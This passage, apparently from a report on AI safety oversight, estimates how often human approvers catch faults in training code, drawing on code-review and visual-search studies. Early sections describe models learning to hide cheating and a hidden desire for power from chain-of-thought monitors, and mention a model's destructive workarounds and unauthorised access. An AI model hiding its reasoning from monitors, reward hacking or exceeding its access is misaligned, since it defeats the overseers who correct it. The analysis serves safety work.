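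Redwood also imagined a model that mentions a hidden desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a worse score only in those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 episodes in a million (Redwood wrote 1.5 in 10,000, a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the leak had hidden something like this at perhaps 3%. OpenAI did not examine such rare admissions in its experiments. The amount of training also matters, because a tiny fraction of a very large run may still be more than any published experiment has used, and OpenAI does not disclose that amount for commercial reasons.

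The strength of this case depends partly on how much one trusts OpenAI. Redwood found it very reasonable if the missing details favour the company, and not convincing at all if the company chose what to report to reassure readers. Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one leak. Models can pick up misleading reasoning from training on earlier models' outputs, and grading only a model's answers can also change its reasoning.

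The leak probably did little harm, but not because of the approvals. Nobody stopped the fault before training, and a more damaging one could have come through the same connection.

### What the leak can do to later signers

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google put stronger pressure on a model's written reasoning by accidentally subjecting it to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The training run was small and produced no released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

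During the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although two small runs are limited evidence.

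The visibility of these shortcuts to a monitor that reads only the reasoning fell from about 89% to about 64%. The leak is therefore worse than an ordinary bug, because it also damages the evidence that later signers use. If the people approving a release had received a chart of how often the model mentioned cheating, they would have seen a drop of 61% and might well have taken it for progress.

The numbers do not apply to Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so it penalized exactly the sentences that monitors need. The graders at Anthropic and OpenAI served other purposes and only incidentally had access to the reasoning.

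### What the disclosures leave out

In their reports, the companies do not say how many people approved the faulty configurations or how many similar faults reviewers stopped. Before a training run, Anthropic checks the environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It says it found and fixed numerous problems this way, but it has not measured how well the check works and knows that the check missed some. Reviewers may have stopped 50 leaks like this one for each that got through, or none, so the disclosures do not show whether the chain of approvals works well against such leaks or is useless.

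These cases do show that the fault can get past whatever approvals the companies had, and at Anthropic it did so for three models. One careless team is also an unlikely explanation, since it happened at three companies. But the number of known cases depends on which companies searched for them. OpenAI found its own by building a program to search, and a company that never searched would have nothing to disclose.

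### Faults of omission

A pull request shows an approver the lines that somebody deleted, but not the lines that somebody forgot to write. Suppose a team prepares twelve new datasets for a training run and the engineer adds only eleven to the list. The approver sees eleven plausible new lines. The run will finish normally, and the model may be worse at whatever the twelfth dataset was supposed to teach it.

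Anthropic believes that an important cause of Mythos Preview's destructive workarounds and unauthorised access was that its training did not cover such situations well enough. Errors in building the training environments may also have contributed. A reviewer could have read every existing environment without finding the gap in coverage, because it consisted of environments that nobody had built. After seeing the behaviour in internal use, Anthropic added several environments that provoke and penalise it. Some start after the model has already misbehaved, to train it to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse.

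A separate list of expected files can help an approver notice the missing dataset. If the team that prepared the data says there should be twelve files and the change lists only eleven, the approver can see that one is missing. The list has to come from someone other than the engineer who made the change, or it may contain the same mistake. A list would not have helped with Mythos Preview unless someone had already thought of the missing situations and included them.

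Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic has chosen not to train against certain problems, including some related to whistleblowing, because it has not yet studied their causes closely enough to fix them properly. An approver who spots a gap has to ask whether it is deliberate, because deliberate gaps and oversights look the same in a list of training environments.

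## How often one reviewer finds a fault that is there to be seen

An approver can miss a fault that is on the screen. Noticing, the third factor in the catch rate, is harder to measure than coverage because measuring it requires knowing how many faults there were to find.

Researchers use three methods, and each can mislead:

- They count how many seeded faults reviewers report. This gives a catch rate directly, but the researchers choose the faults, and the reviewers are usually volunteers reading unfamiliar code that nobody will ever run.
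- They wait for bugs to turn up and trace each one back to the review that let it through. This method uses real work but counts only misses, because a fault that a reviewer stopped never becomes a bug report.
- They sort review comments by subject and count those about defects. This gives the catches without the misses.

### Formal inspections

The highest detection rates come from formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team that included the program's designer, its coder and a tester. They prepared individually, met to go through the code with a written checklist, and passed it only after someone had verified the corrections. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

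That is a team's best result, and one reader would find fewer. If four people worked independently and each found a third of the errors, together they would find about 80%. In practice, readers tend to miss the same errors, so each of the four would have to find somewhat more than a third to reach 80%. A removal rate like this also leaves out errors that nobody ever discovered, so it is probably too high.

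In the 1990s, Lawrence Votta questioned whether inspectors needed to meet. He found that they discovered most defects while preparing alone, and other researchers later found no significant difference between inspections with and without a meeting. Software teams gradually dropped the meeting, but most also dropped the moderator, the assigned roles and the formal check on corrections. Votta's result supports reading alone, but it doesn't show that a colleague who looks at a pull request between other tasks will find as much as an inspector who set time aside to prepare.

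Burke's *The best ways to find bugs in your code* cites lower figures from the software author Steve McConnell. No single technique, whether testing or human inspection, had a typical detection rate above 75%, and the average was about 40%.

### What reviewers write about

Many programmers say they review code mainly to find defects, but most of their comments are about something else. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. The paper also sorted 570 comments from 200 discussions by hand. Of these, 78 (14%) concerned defects, while 165 (29%) suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Among the comments on defects, 65 pointed out logic errors, mostly simple ones such as a forgotten special case, and five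 were about security.

The sample included only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying, that catch would be missing.

Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that required the most understanding, and some admitted that in unfamiliar code they looked only for obvious bugs. In the survey, 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed.

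*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) gave similar figures two years later. About 15% of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can work with the code later. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and does not describe the sample or method behind these percentages. Its agreement with the earlier study is some reassurance, although both sets of figures come from Microsoft.

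Czerwonka and colleagues also measured how much a reviewer's familiarity with the code matters. Code authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. This suggests that an approver from another team will see less, although a useful comment need not be about a fault.

The 14% and 15% figures are the share of review comments that are about defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose a change contains two faults, and a reviewer finds both and also makes twelve comments about naming. Only 14% of the comments are about defects, even though the reviewer caught both faults. A reviewer who writes a single comment, about one fault out of ten, would score 100% by the same measure.

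### Tracing bugs back to the review

The figure that sounds worst for code review comes from *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015), which examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, accepted in 2013. It concluded that 54% of these reviews had missed a bug.

A standard algorithm called SZZ identified the bugs. It starts from a later fix and finds the earlier change that last touched each line the fix removed or altered. It treats that change as the source of the bug unless the change entered the code after someone reported the problem. Any review that approved a change identified this way counts as a miss.

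The other 46% of Mozilla's reviews were of changes with no known bug, so they don't show how many bugs reviewers caught. Two projects could each accept 1,000 changes, of which 540 turn out to be faulty, and both would report that 54% of reviews missed a bug. They would report the same figure even if reviewers at one project had already sent back another 1,000 faulty changes, catching 65% of the total, and reviewers at the other had sent back none.

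The 54% is also an uncertain measure of what reviewers missed. Mozilla's tracking system did not separate bugs from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues treated every later change as a fix. A good line could therefore count as faulty because somebody extended it a few months later. When the researchers checked 429 of the algorithm's candidates by hand, 9% were false alarms caused by edits to formatting, comments or blank lines. The algorithm can also undercount faulty changes because it ignores added lines, so it can't trace a fix that only adds a forgotten check back to an earlier change. Nor does it measure whether the reviewer could have seen the bug in the change. Earlier estimates of the share of faulty changes ranged from 10% to 74% depending on the project.

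Tracing is more useful for comparing reviews within one project. At Mozilla, reviewers with less experience or a longer review queue missed more bugs, and changes that more developers had discussed contained fewer bugs. These and the other factors in the researchers' models explained only about 12% to 17% of the variation. Reviews with more comments from the reviewer were sometimes more likely to have missed a bug, probably because difficult changes get more comments.

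McIntosh and others linked low participation in review to more defects in open-source software. But researchers who applied the same measures at Sony Mobile found no relationship between defects and either participation or the share of changes reviewed. Counting participants is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they find faults.

### Security flaws

Reviewers rarely comment on security. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests at ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. In the Chromium browser project, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. Experiments with seeded faults can measure how many flaws every reviewer misses, which these counts cannot.

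Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change contained an ordinary logic bug and one of two security flaws. One flaw was SQL injection, a textbook mistake in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting an attacker insert their own commands. The other was a missing check on a number, which let a user gain an advantage by entering a negative value. Each flaw was visible in the changed lines, and the researchers did not mention security beforehand.

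After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let anyone who had missed it look again.

In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) gave 150 people a 160-line change to a website's registration code. The change had two security flaws: it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method, and it had an error message that could write users' login data to a log file. Some reviewers got no special instructions. Others learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security issues, and some of these also got a checklist.

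| Seeded fault | Share who found it without a prompt | Share who found it with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logic bug (2021) | 52% | No additional finds on the second look |
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81%, counting both looks |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% | 32%, counting both looks |
| Outdated password protection (2022) | 21% | 61%, told at the start |
| Login data in an error message (2022) | 3% | 46%, told at the start |

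The difference between the two flaws of 2021 is striking because in both, the program accepts what a user types without checking it. Reviewers who found the SQL injection often said they knew the pattern. To find the unchecked number, reviewers had to imagine a user entering something odd and work out what would happen. Even after the warning, two thirds of those given the version with the unchecked number never found the flaw.

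The 2022 prompt is the more realistic one, because a company can always ask reviewers to think about security but can't tell them that a particular change contains a flaw unless it already knows. Braz and colleagues say in the abstract that this prompt makes detection eight times as probable, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The share of reviewers who found the outdated password protection roughly tripled. For the error message, it rose from 1 in 33 to 19 in 41.

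Many reviewers therefore knew enough to find the flaws but weren't looking for them. One unprompted participant who missed the outdated method wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". Braz and Bacchelli (2022) found the same habit outside the laboratory, through ten interviews and a survey of 182 practitioners. Most developers did not immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

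Checklists did not significantly improve on the simple request, even when the researchers tailored a seven-item list to the change and its flaws. One reason may be that a list doesn't supply missing knowledge. Among prompted reviewers who still missed the outdated password protection, the most common explanation was that they didn't know enough about it.

A prompt to look for one kind of fault may also narrow a reviewer's attention. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who had missed the ordinary bug the first time found it when looking again for a vulnerability. But the experiment was not designed to measure this effect, and some reviewers may instead have skimmed the parts they thought they knew.

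In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers solely to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A company that tests its reviewers with seeded faults should therefore count false alarms too, because a reviewer who flags everything may otherwise get the best score.

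### Whether review is for finding bugs

Some programmers think it is a mistake to expect review to catch many faults. Glyph writes in *What Is Code Review For?* that "Code review is not for catching bugs," arguing that people get tired and don't reliably see what they aren't looking for. Microsoft researchers make a weaker claim in their 2015 paper than its title suggests. They say reviews often fail to find functional problems that should block a change. In *CodeFlow*, a later discussion of this work, Czerwonka, Greiler and colleagues again reported that only 15% of comments related to bugs, while at least half were about maintainability.

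The experiments support Glyph's point about attention, since a one-line request made such a difference. But about half of reviewers found an ordinary bug and about two thirds found a textbook vulnerability with no help. This is hard to reconcile with the view that review isn't for catching bugs.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* challenges the 15% figure. It points out that only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. In the same way, a small share of comments can account for a large share of the bugs found. The post also argues that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would include one about a defect. This is slightly too high. If every review had four comments and those about defects were spread at random, 48% of reviews would have at least one comment about a defect. The share would be lower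 if the defects clustered in the worst changes.

The post relies on second-hand evidence, citing a 2003 book for the claim that code review and pair programming find an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. That could well be true of some teams, but the figure doesn't measure how often a single approver finds a fault.

Other defenders say that review prevents faults before anyone comments. One Microsoft manager told Bacchelli and Bird that explaining code to colleagues "drives a higher standard of coding" and that the process might matter more than the result. Programmers in the same study valued review for producing better solutions and spreading knowledge of the code. These benefits are plausible, but the study's evidence for them comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

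Even if authors take more care when they expect a review, the reviewer's catch rate doesn't rise. Suppose an author fixes 50 of 100 faults before submitting the code, and the reviewer finds half of the rest. Only 25 faults get through, but the reviewer's rate is still 50%. It could even fall, because a careful author probably removes the easy faults first. A manager deciding whether to abolish review should count the faults that authors fix before submitting, but an auditor who wants to know what the approver would stop should not.

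### A range for one attentive reviewer

A reasonable estimate is that one attentive reviewer notices 45% to 65% of familiar kinds of faults in a small, readable change. The best evidence is the detection rates of 52% for the ordinary bug and 65% for SQL injection. The range starts below 52% because results from a sample of 146 people could easily be off by several percentage points.

When a reviewer has to find a security flaw or logic fault by reasoning, and hasn't been asked to look for that kind of fault, a more realistic detection rate is 5% to 25%. The three relevant measurements are 3%, 21% and 21%. The 3% comes from one person out of 33 finding the fault, so the true rate could be as high as about 16%. For reviewers who have been asked to look for that kind of fault, 30% to 60% is reasonable.

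These lower ranges probably still overstate how often a reviewer finds deep faults of logic. In the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, a reviewer could understand every flaw from the changed lines alone, without following a value through several files.

A real approver could do better than the volunteers, because a colleague usually knows the surrounding code and the volunteers did not. A real approver could also do worse, because the researchers excluded volunteers who had skimmed the task or left no remarks, and a company can't exclude its careless approvers so easily. Larger changes and heavier workloads further reduce the share of faults a reviewer finds.

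None of these studies tested training code, so applying the ranges to it is a matter of judgement. The 45% to 65% range should apply fairly well to mistakes any programmer would recognise, such as a reward function that gives points for failed tests instead of passed ones. It applies less well when the code does exactly what its author intended and the problem is what a model will learn from it.

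One example is the reward function that gives a point when no test has failed, which closely resembles the unchecked number in the holiday program. In both cases the code accepts a value that its author didn't think about, which an employee can exploit by entering a negative number, or a model by switching off the tests. The 21% who found the unchecked number are therefore a better guide than the 65% who found the SQL injection. At a rate of about 20%, instead of the 60% assumed in the earlier example, the approvers would stop about 8 of the 100 faulty changes instead of 24.

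Engineers at an AI company may do better, because they have seen many models cheat in this way. A reward for tests that never ran could be as familiar to them as SQL injection is to a web developer. An AI company could easily check this with seeded faults, but none has published such a test.

A company could ask everyone who reviews a reward function to describe one way a model might earn the reward without doing the task. The experiments suggest that a short instruction like this can help a good deal. But they tested each reviewer only once, and people may stop reading an instruction that appears on every pull request.

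## How workload, fatigue and the rarity of faults lower the catch rate

The volunteers in those experiments read one small change, had no queue waiting, and could guess that the researchers had hidden something in it. An approver at work may have too much to read, may have been reading for hours, and may not have seen a serious fault in months. Each of these conditions lowers the share of visible faults the approver notices, but researchers have measured the effect much better for images than for code.

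### Large changes

The best-known advice on the size of a change comes from a study at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product before it entered the codebase. SmartBear, which sells the review software they used, collected data from 2,500 reviews and published its conclusions in 2006. In an article on the website CM Crossroads, it recommended reviewing 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most, and reading fewer than about 500 lines an hour. It concluded that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

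These limits are based on defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines, which dropped sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines. The catch rate can't be calculated from density, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose reviewers find 10 defects in a 200-line change and 10 in a 1,000-line change. The density falls from 50 to 10 defects per 1,000 lines. But if the small change contained 20 defects and the large one, mostly copied code, contained only 12, the catch rate rises from 50% to 83%.

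Elsewhere in the study, SmartBear took low defect density as a good sign. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who found hardly any defects. After examining 300 of these reviews, SmartBear concluded that the authors had removed the defects while writing the notes. That may be right, but large changes could also have had fewer defects per line. The limits are a sensible rule of thumb, but they don't provide a number for the catch-rate formula.

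*First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on file order, comes closer. The researchers had 106 people, most of them software developers, review a code change with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and randomly assigned which defect came first.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
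| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

With both defects combined, reviewers were about 30% less likely to find a defect in the last file than in the first, but taken separately, only the difference for the special-case defect was statistically significant. Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which may explain part of the gap. Yet 73% said that the position of the special-case defect had not influenced them.

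Two 2026 papers by Rahman, Codabux and Roy cite this experiment. They report separate studies, neither of them an experiment. *Breaking the Alphabet* surveyed 1,355 developers about the alphabetical order in which most review tools list files, and 63.9% voiced concern that it might make them miss bugs. *Does Order Matter?* analysed 330,343 past pull requests.

Both papers report that position changed the chance of finding a defect by 64%, but that figure is the drop in the odds for the special-case defect alone. The share of reviewers who found that defect fell by about 40%, from 61% to 36%.

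In the past pull requests, the effect of position was tiny. Later bug fixes touched 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. But a file counted as buggy if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error". This measure labeled more than half of all files buggy, so it could easily hide a real difference. Files in larger changes did get less attention. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%.

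### A queue that grew faster than the number of reviewers

Small changes can also overload a reviewer if there are enough of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

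By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the share of pull requests that received comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a human only approved without comment stayed near 50%, and the rest had no human review. Because more pull requests skipped human review, the number each reviewer looked at probably grew less than the load did, to perhaps 1.6 times its earlier level.

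When the load doubles and the number of reviews with comments stays the same, the most likely explanation is that reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved everything else quickly, though an approval without comments can also follow a careful reading. Reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for quick approval. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

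Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier one declined slightly. The lost scrutiny may have done little harm. Most review comments concern maintainability, and tests or automated reviewers may have caught what hurried people missed. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

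The other reading is that revert counts miss the faults that matter. A change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old or new defects. They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

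Which reading fits depends partly on what share of faults the reviewers had been catching. If their catch rate had fallen from 60% to 30%, the share of faults getting through would have risen from 40% to 70%, and reverts would probably have risen noticeably. If it had fallen from 20% to 10%, the share getting through would have risen only from 80% to 90%, which is easy to miss. The stable number of reverts is therefore fair evidence that review of ordinary bugs did not collapse, but weak evidence about subtle faults, which reviewers already seldom caught.

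Reverts would be even less informative for reward functions. An engineer who discovers that a model has learned to switch off tests will probably correct the next training run rather than revert the old pull request, because reverting it would not change the model already trained.

### Hours of reading

Many reviewers say the extra work is wearing them out. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Among the 322 who answered the questions on fatigue, 56% said review drained them more than it had before AI-assisted coding, and 24% disagreed. On patience and focus, 53% reported having less, and 19% disagreed.

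In a larger group of respondents, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 41% said they felt pressure to review faster at least that often. One developer said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Only 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and tired reviewers may have been more likely to respond because they wanted to complain. More importantly, the survey recorded how reviewers felt but did not test what they missed. Some reviewers may compensate for tiredness by concentrating on the riskiest changes, and others may skim without realising it even when rested.

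SmartBear advises reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, also on thin evidence. It derived the one-hour limit mainly from its other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take an hour, and otherwise relied on what is "generally known" about concentration. None of these sources compares how many faults the same reviewer finds in the first hour and in the third. Long sessions are a good reason to test a reviewer with seeded faults, but this evidence doesn't justify subtracting a fixed percentage from the catch rate.

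### Faults that reviewers stop expecting

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when one was present in half of the searches, and 30% when one was present in 1% of them.

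Rarity also affects experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Later, six radiologists read all 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

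One kind of target can be rare even when targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's sensitivity (their ability to tell a target from everything else) stayed about the same on average, but they raised their criterion (the amount of evidence they required before reporting a target).

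Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person finds 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 6% of the images without one. In the standard model of such decisions, the same person might find only 70% of targets, but raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of the images without one, if they required stronger evidence before reporting a target. A reviewer who has stopped expecting faults may therefore look better to colleagues, because most of the objections they still raise are correct.

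Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people searching for common and rare targets. If they are right, rarity lowers the catch rate mainly by letting attention drift, and its effect can't be cleanly separated from that of fatigue.

Caruso and colleagues combined experiments on medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, so applying their results to code takes some guesswork. One reason to expect a smaller effect in code review is that a reviewer follows an argument through the code, often for many minutes, instead of giving a quick yes or no to a picture. Another is that the effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that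 studies with weak results are missing from the literature.

In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the reverse effect, and people start counting borderline cases as targets. A reviewer who seldom finds a bug might similarly start objecting to variable names. Experience doesn't seem to help, as Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

Serious faults are much rarer than ordinary defects. SmartBear expects at least 20 defects per 1,000 lines even in mature code, so a 100-line change would typically contain a couple. The ten open-source projects described earlier had about one known vulnerable change per 650 review requests, or 0.15%, which is close to the frequency of the items that players nearly always missed. Faults such as a grader accidentally receiving a model's chain of thought may be rarer still. The low-prevalence effect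 therefore probably lowers the catch rate only a little for everyday bugs and most for the faults that would harm a company most.

In Wolfe's experiment and in the hospital, the detection rate for rare targets was about 75% to 80% of the rate for common ones. If the same loss applied to code, the catch rate for familiar faults in a small change would fall from 45% to 65% to roughly 34% to 52% where those faults are rare. That is a reasonable provisional correction, but nobody has tested it on code review.

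### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask the user for permission before they run a command. Users approve one request after another, and almost all of the requests are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

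Most commands are safe and users should approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when there is something to discuss. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

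A long run of harmless requests tires people and leads them to expect another harmless one, so the test can't show how much of this decline is due to fatigue and how much to rarity.

The figures also come from a post promoting a feature that replaces the requests with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A code reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a colleague's change should do far better. The test is a better guide to how people handle requests that take seconds to review and should nearly always be approved, such as a coworker's request for temporary access to model weights.

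### One reviewer with twice the queue

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week for review, which is within the usual range in the survey by Newman and colleagues. In the first scenario, the reviewer receives 20 changes of 150 lines each. In the second, the number of changes doubles. In the third, the number doubles and the changes also become longer, by about the same proportion as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

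| | Before | Twice as many changes | Twice as many, and longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Minutes per change | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Lines per change | 150 | 150 | 260 |
| Lines per hour | 375 | 750 | 1,300 |

The reviewer starts within SmartBear's speed limit and ends well above the speed at which SmartBear doubts that anyone is reading. No single change exceeds 400 lines, so a rule about the size of changes would not have flagged the problem.

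It does not follow that the catch rate halves. That depends on what the reviewer did with the 24 minutes and on how the reviewer divides the time now. If the reviewer used to notice 60% of visible faults, these are some of the possibilities:

| How the reviewer copes | Share of visible faults noticed |
|---|---|
| Finds everything in the first 12 minutes anyway | 60% |
| Reads half the changes as before, chosen so that they include 80% of the faults, and waves the rest through | 48% |
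| Reads every change for 12 minutes, with each minute equally likely to reveal a fault not yet noticed | 37% |
| Reads half the changes as before, chosen at random, and waves the rest through | 30% |

The catch rate could be lower than any of these. If the reviewer needs 15 minutes to understand a change well enough to find faults in it, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each change would find almost none.

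In the data from He and colleagues, the number of commented reviews held steady, which best fits a reviewer who reads some changes closely and approves the rest with little scrutiny. But the data don't show how well reviewers chose which changes to read closely, and that choice is the only difference between the 48% and 30% in the table.

The number of faults that get through rises faster than the catch rate falls. If one change in ten has a visible fault, the reviewer receives two faulty changes a week before the queue doubles and four afterwards. With the catch rate down to 37%, the reviewer stops about 1.5 a week, up from 1.2, and lets through about 2.5, up from 0.8. A manager who counts only the faults caught would conclude that review had improved.

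## What a second and a third signature add

A company whose reviewers miss too many faults may ask for another signature. If each reviewer misses 60% of visible faults, independently of the others, two together should miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and three about 22%. The share caught would rise from 40% with one reviewer to 64% with two and 78% with three.

This sum assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to find a fault the first missed as any other fault. They rarely are, because a fault that got past one reviewer is usually harder to find than most, and the second reviewer often works from the same information or trusts the first signature.

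### Why reviewers miss the same faults

Two reviewers can miss the same faults even when they work separately. Suppose half the faults are easy and each reviewer finds 70% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 10%, for an average of 40%. Together, two reviewers find 91% of the easy faults but only 19% of the hard ones. That is 55% overall, compared with 64% if each reviewer had a 40% chance of finding every fault. Much of the second reviewer's work goes into finding easy faults again. Experiments by Braz and colleagues showed a similar spread, with unprompted reviewers finding one security flaw 65% of the time and another 3% of the time. Shared training adds to the problem, because people who learned the same things find the same faults easy.

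Reviewers who work from the same summary also inherit its mistakes. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of a taxpayer who hands a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm may catch every arithmetic error but can't catch the false expenses, because its own calculations start from them.

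The senior leaders at OpenAI who can each veto a training run are in a similar position, since they all receive the same safety case. If it includes the false claim that rewards do not depend on the chain of thought, several leaders are hardly more likely than one to catch the error. The dissent report may help, but its writer starts from the finished argument.

Trust in the first person has a similar effect. Pharmacy Times (2003) warned pharmacists against asking a colleague to check a prescription "for 10 mg of Zyrtec", because the colleague may then confirm that dose even if it is wrong. The risk is greater if the person asking is senior.

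Swain and Guttmann describe how trust made an inspection ineffective at an assembly plant. An inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened, then read the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler then watched the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped tightening when the inspector said the reading was fine. Only the inspector was reading the meter, and nobody was checking the target value. An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught the usual 90% of errors would have underestimated the risk of failure by a factor of ten.

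### Formulas from nuclear safety

Swain and Guttmann wrote their handbook (final edition 1983) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to help analysts estimate how often human error would disable a plant's safety equipment. The handbook divides dependence into five levels. Each level has a formula that uses N, the share of faults a reviewer misses when working alone, to give the chance that an equally good second reviewer misses a fault the first one missed.

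| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses it too | With N = 0.6 | Share the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.60 | 64% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.66 | 61% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.80 | 52% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 40% |

Each formula moves the second reviewer's miss rate part of the way from N to 1, by 5% of the distance for low dependence, about 15% for moderate dependence and half for high dependence. With high dependence, for example, a miss rate of 0.6 rises to 0.8, so the pair misses 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the faults and catches 52%.

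These steps rest on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann chose them because they led to "believable answers" for nuclear plants. They rejected one version because the jump from no dependence to low dependence was too large, and another because it made joint failures look too rare. They also say analysts should use real data instead of the formulas wherever they have it.

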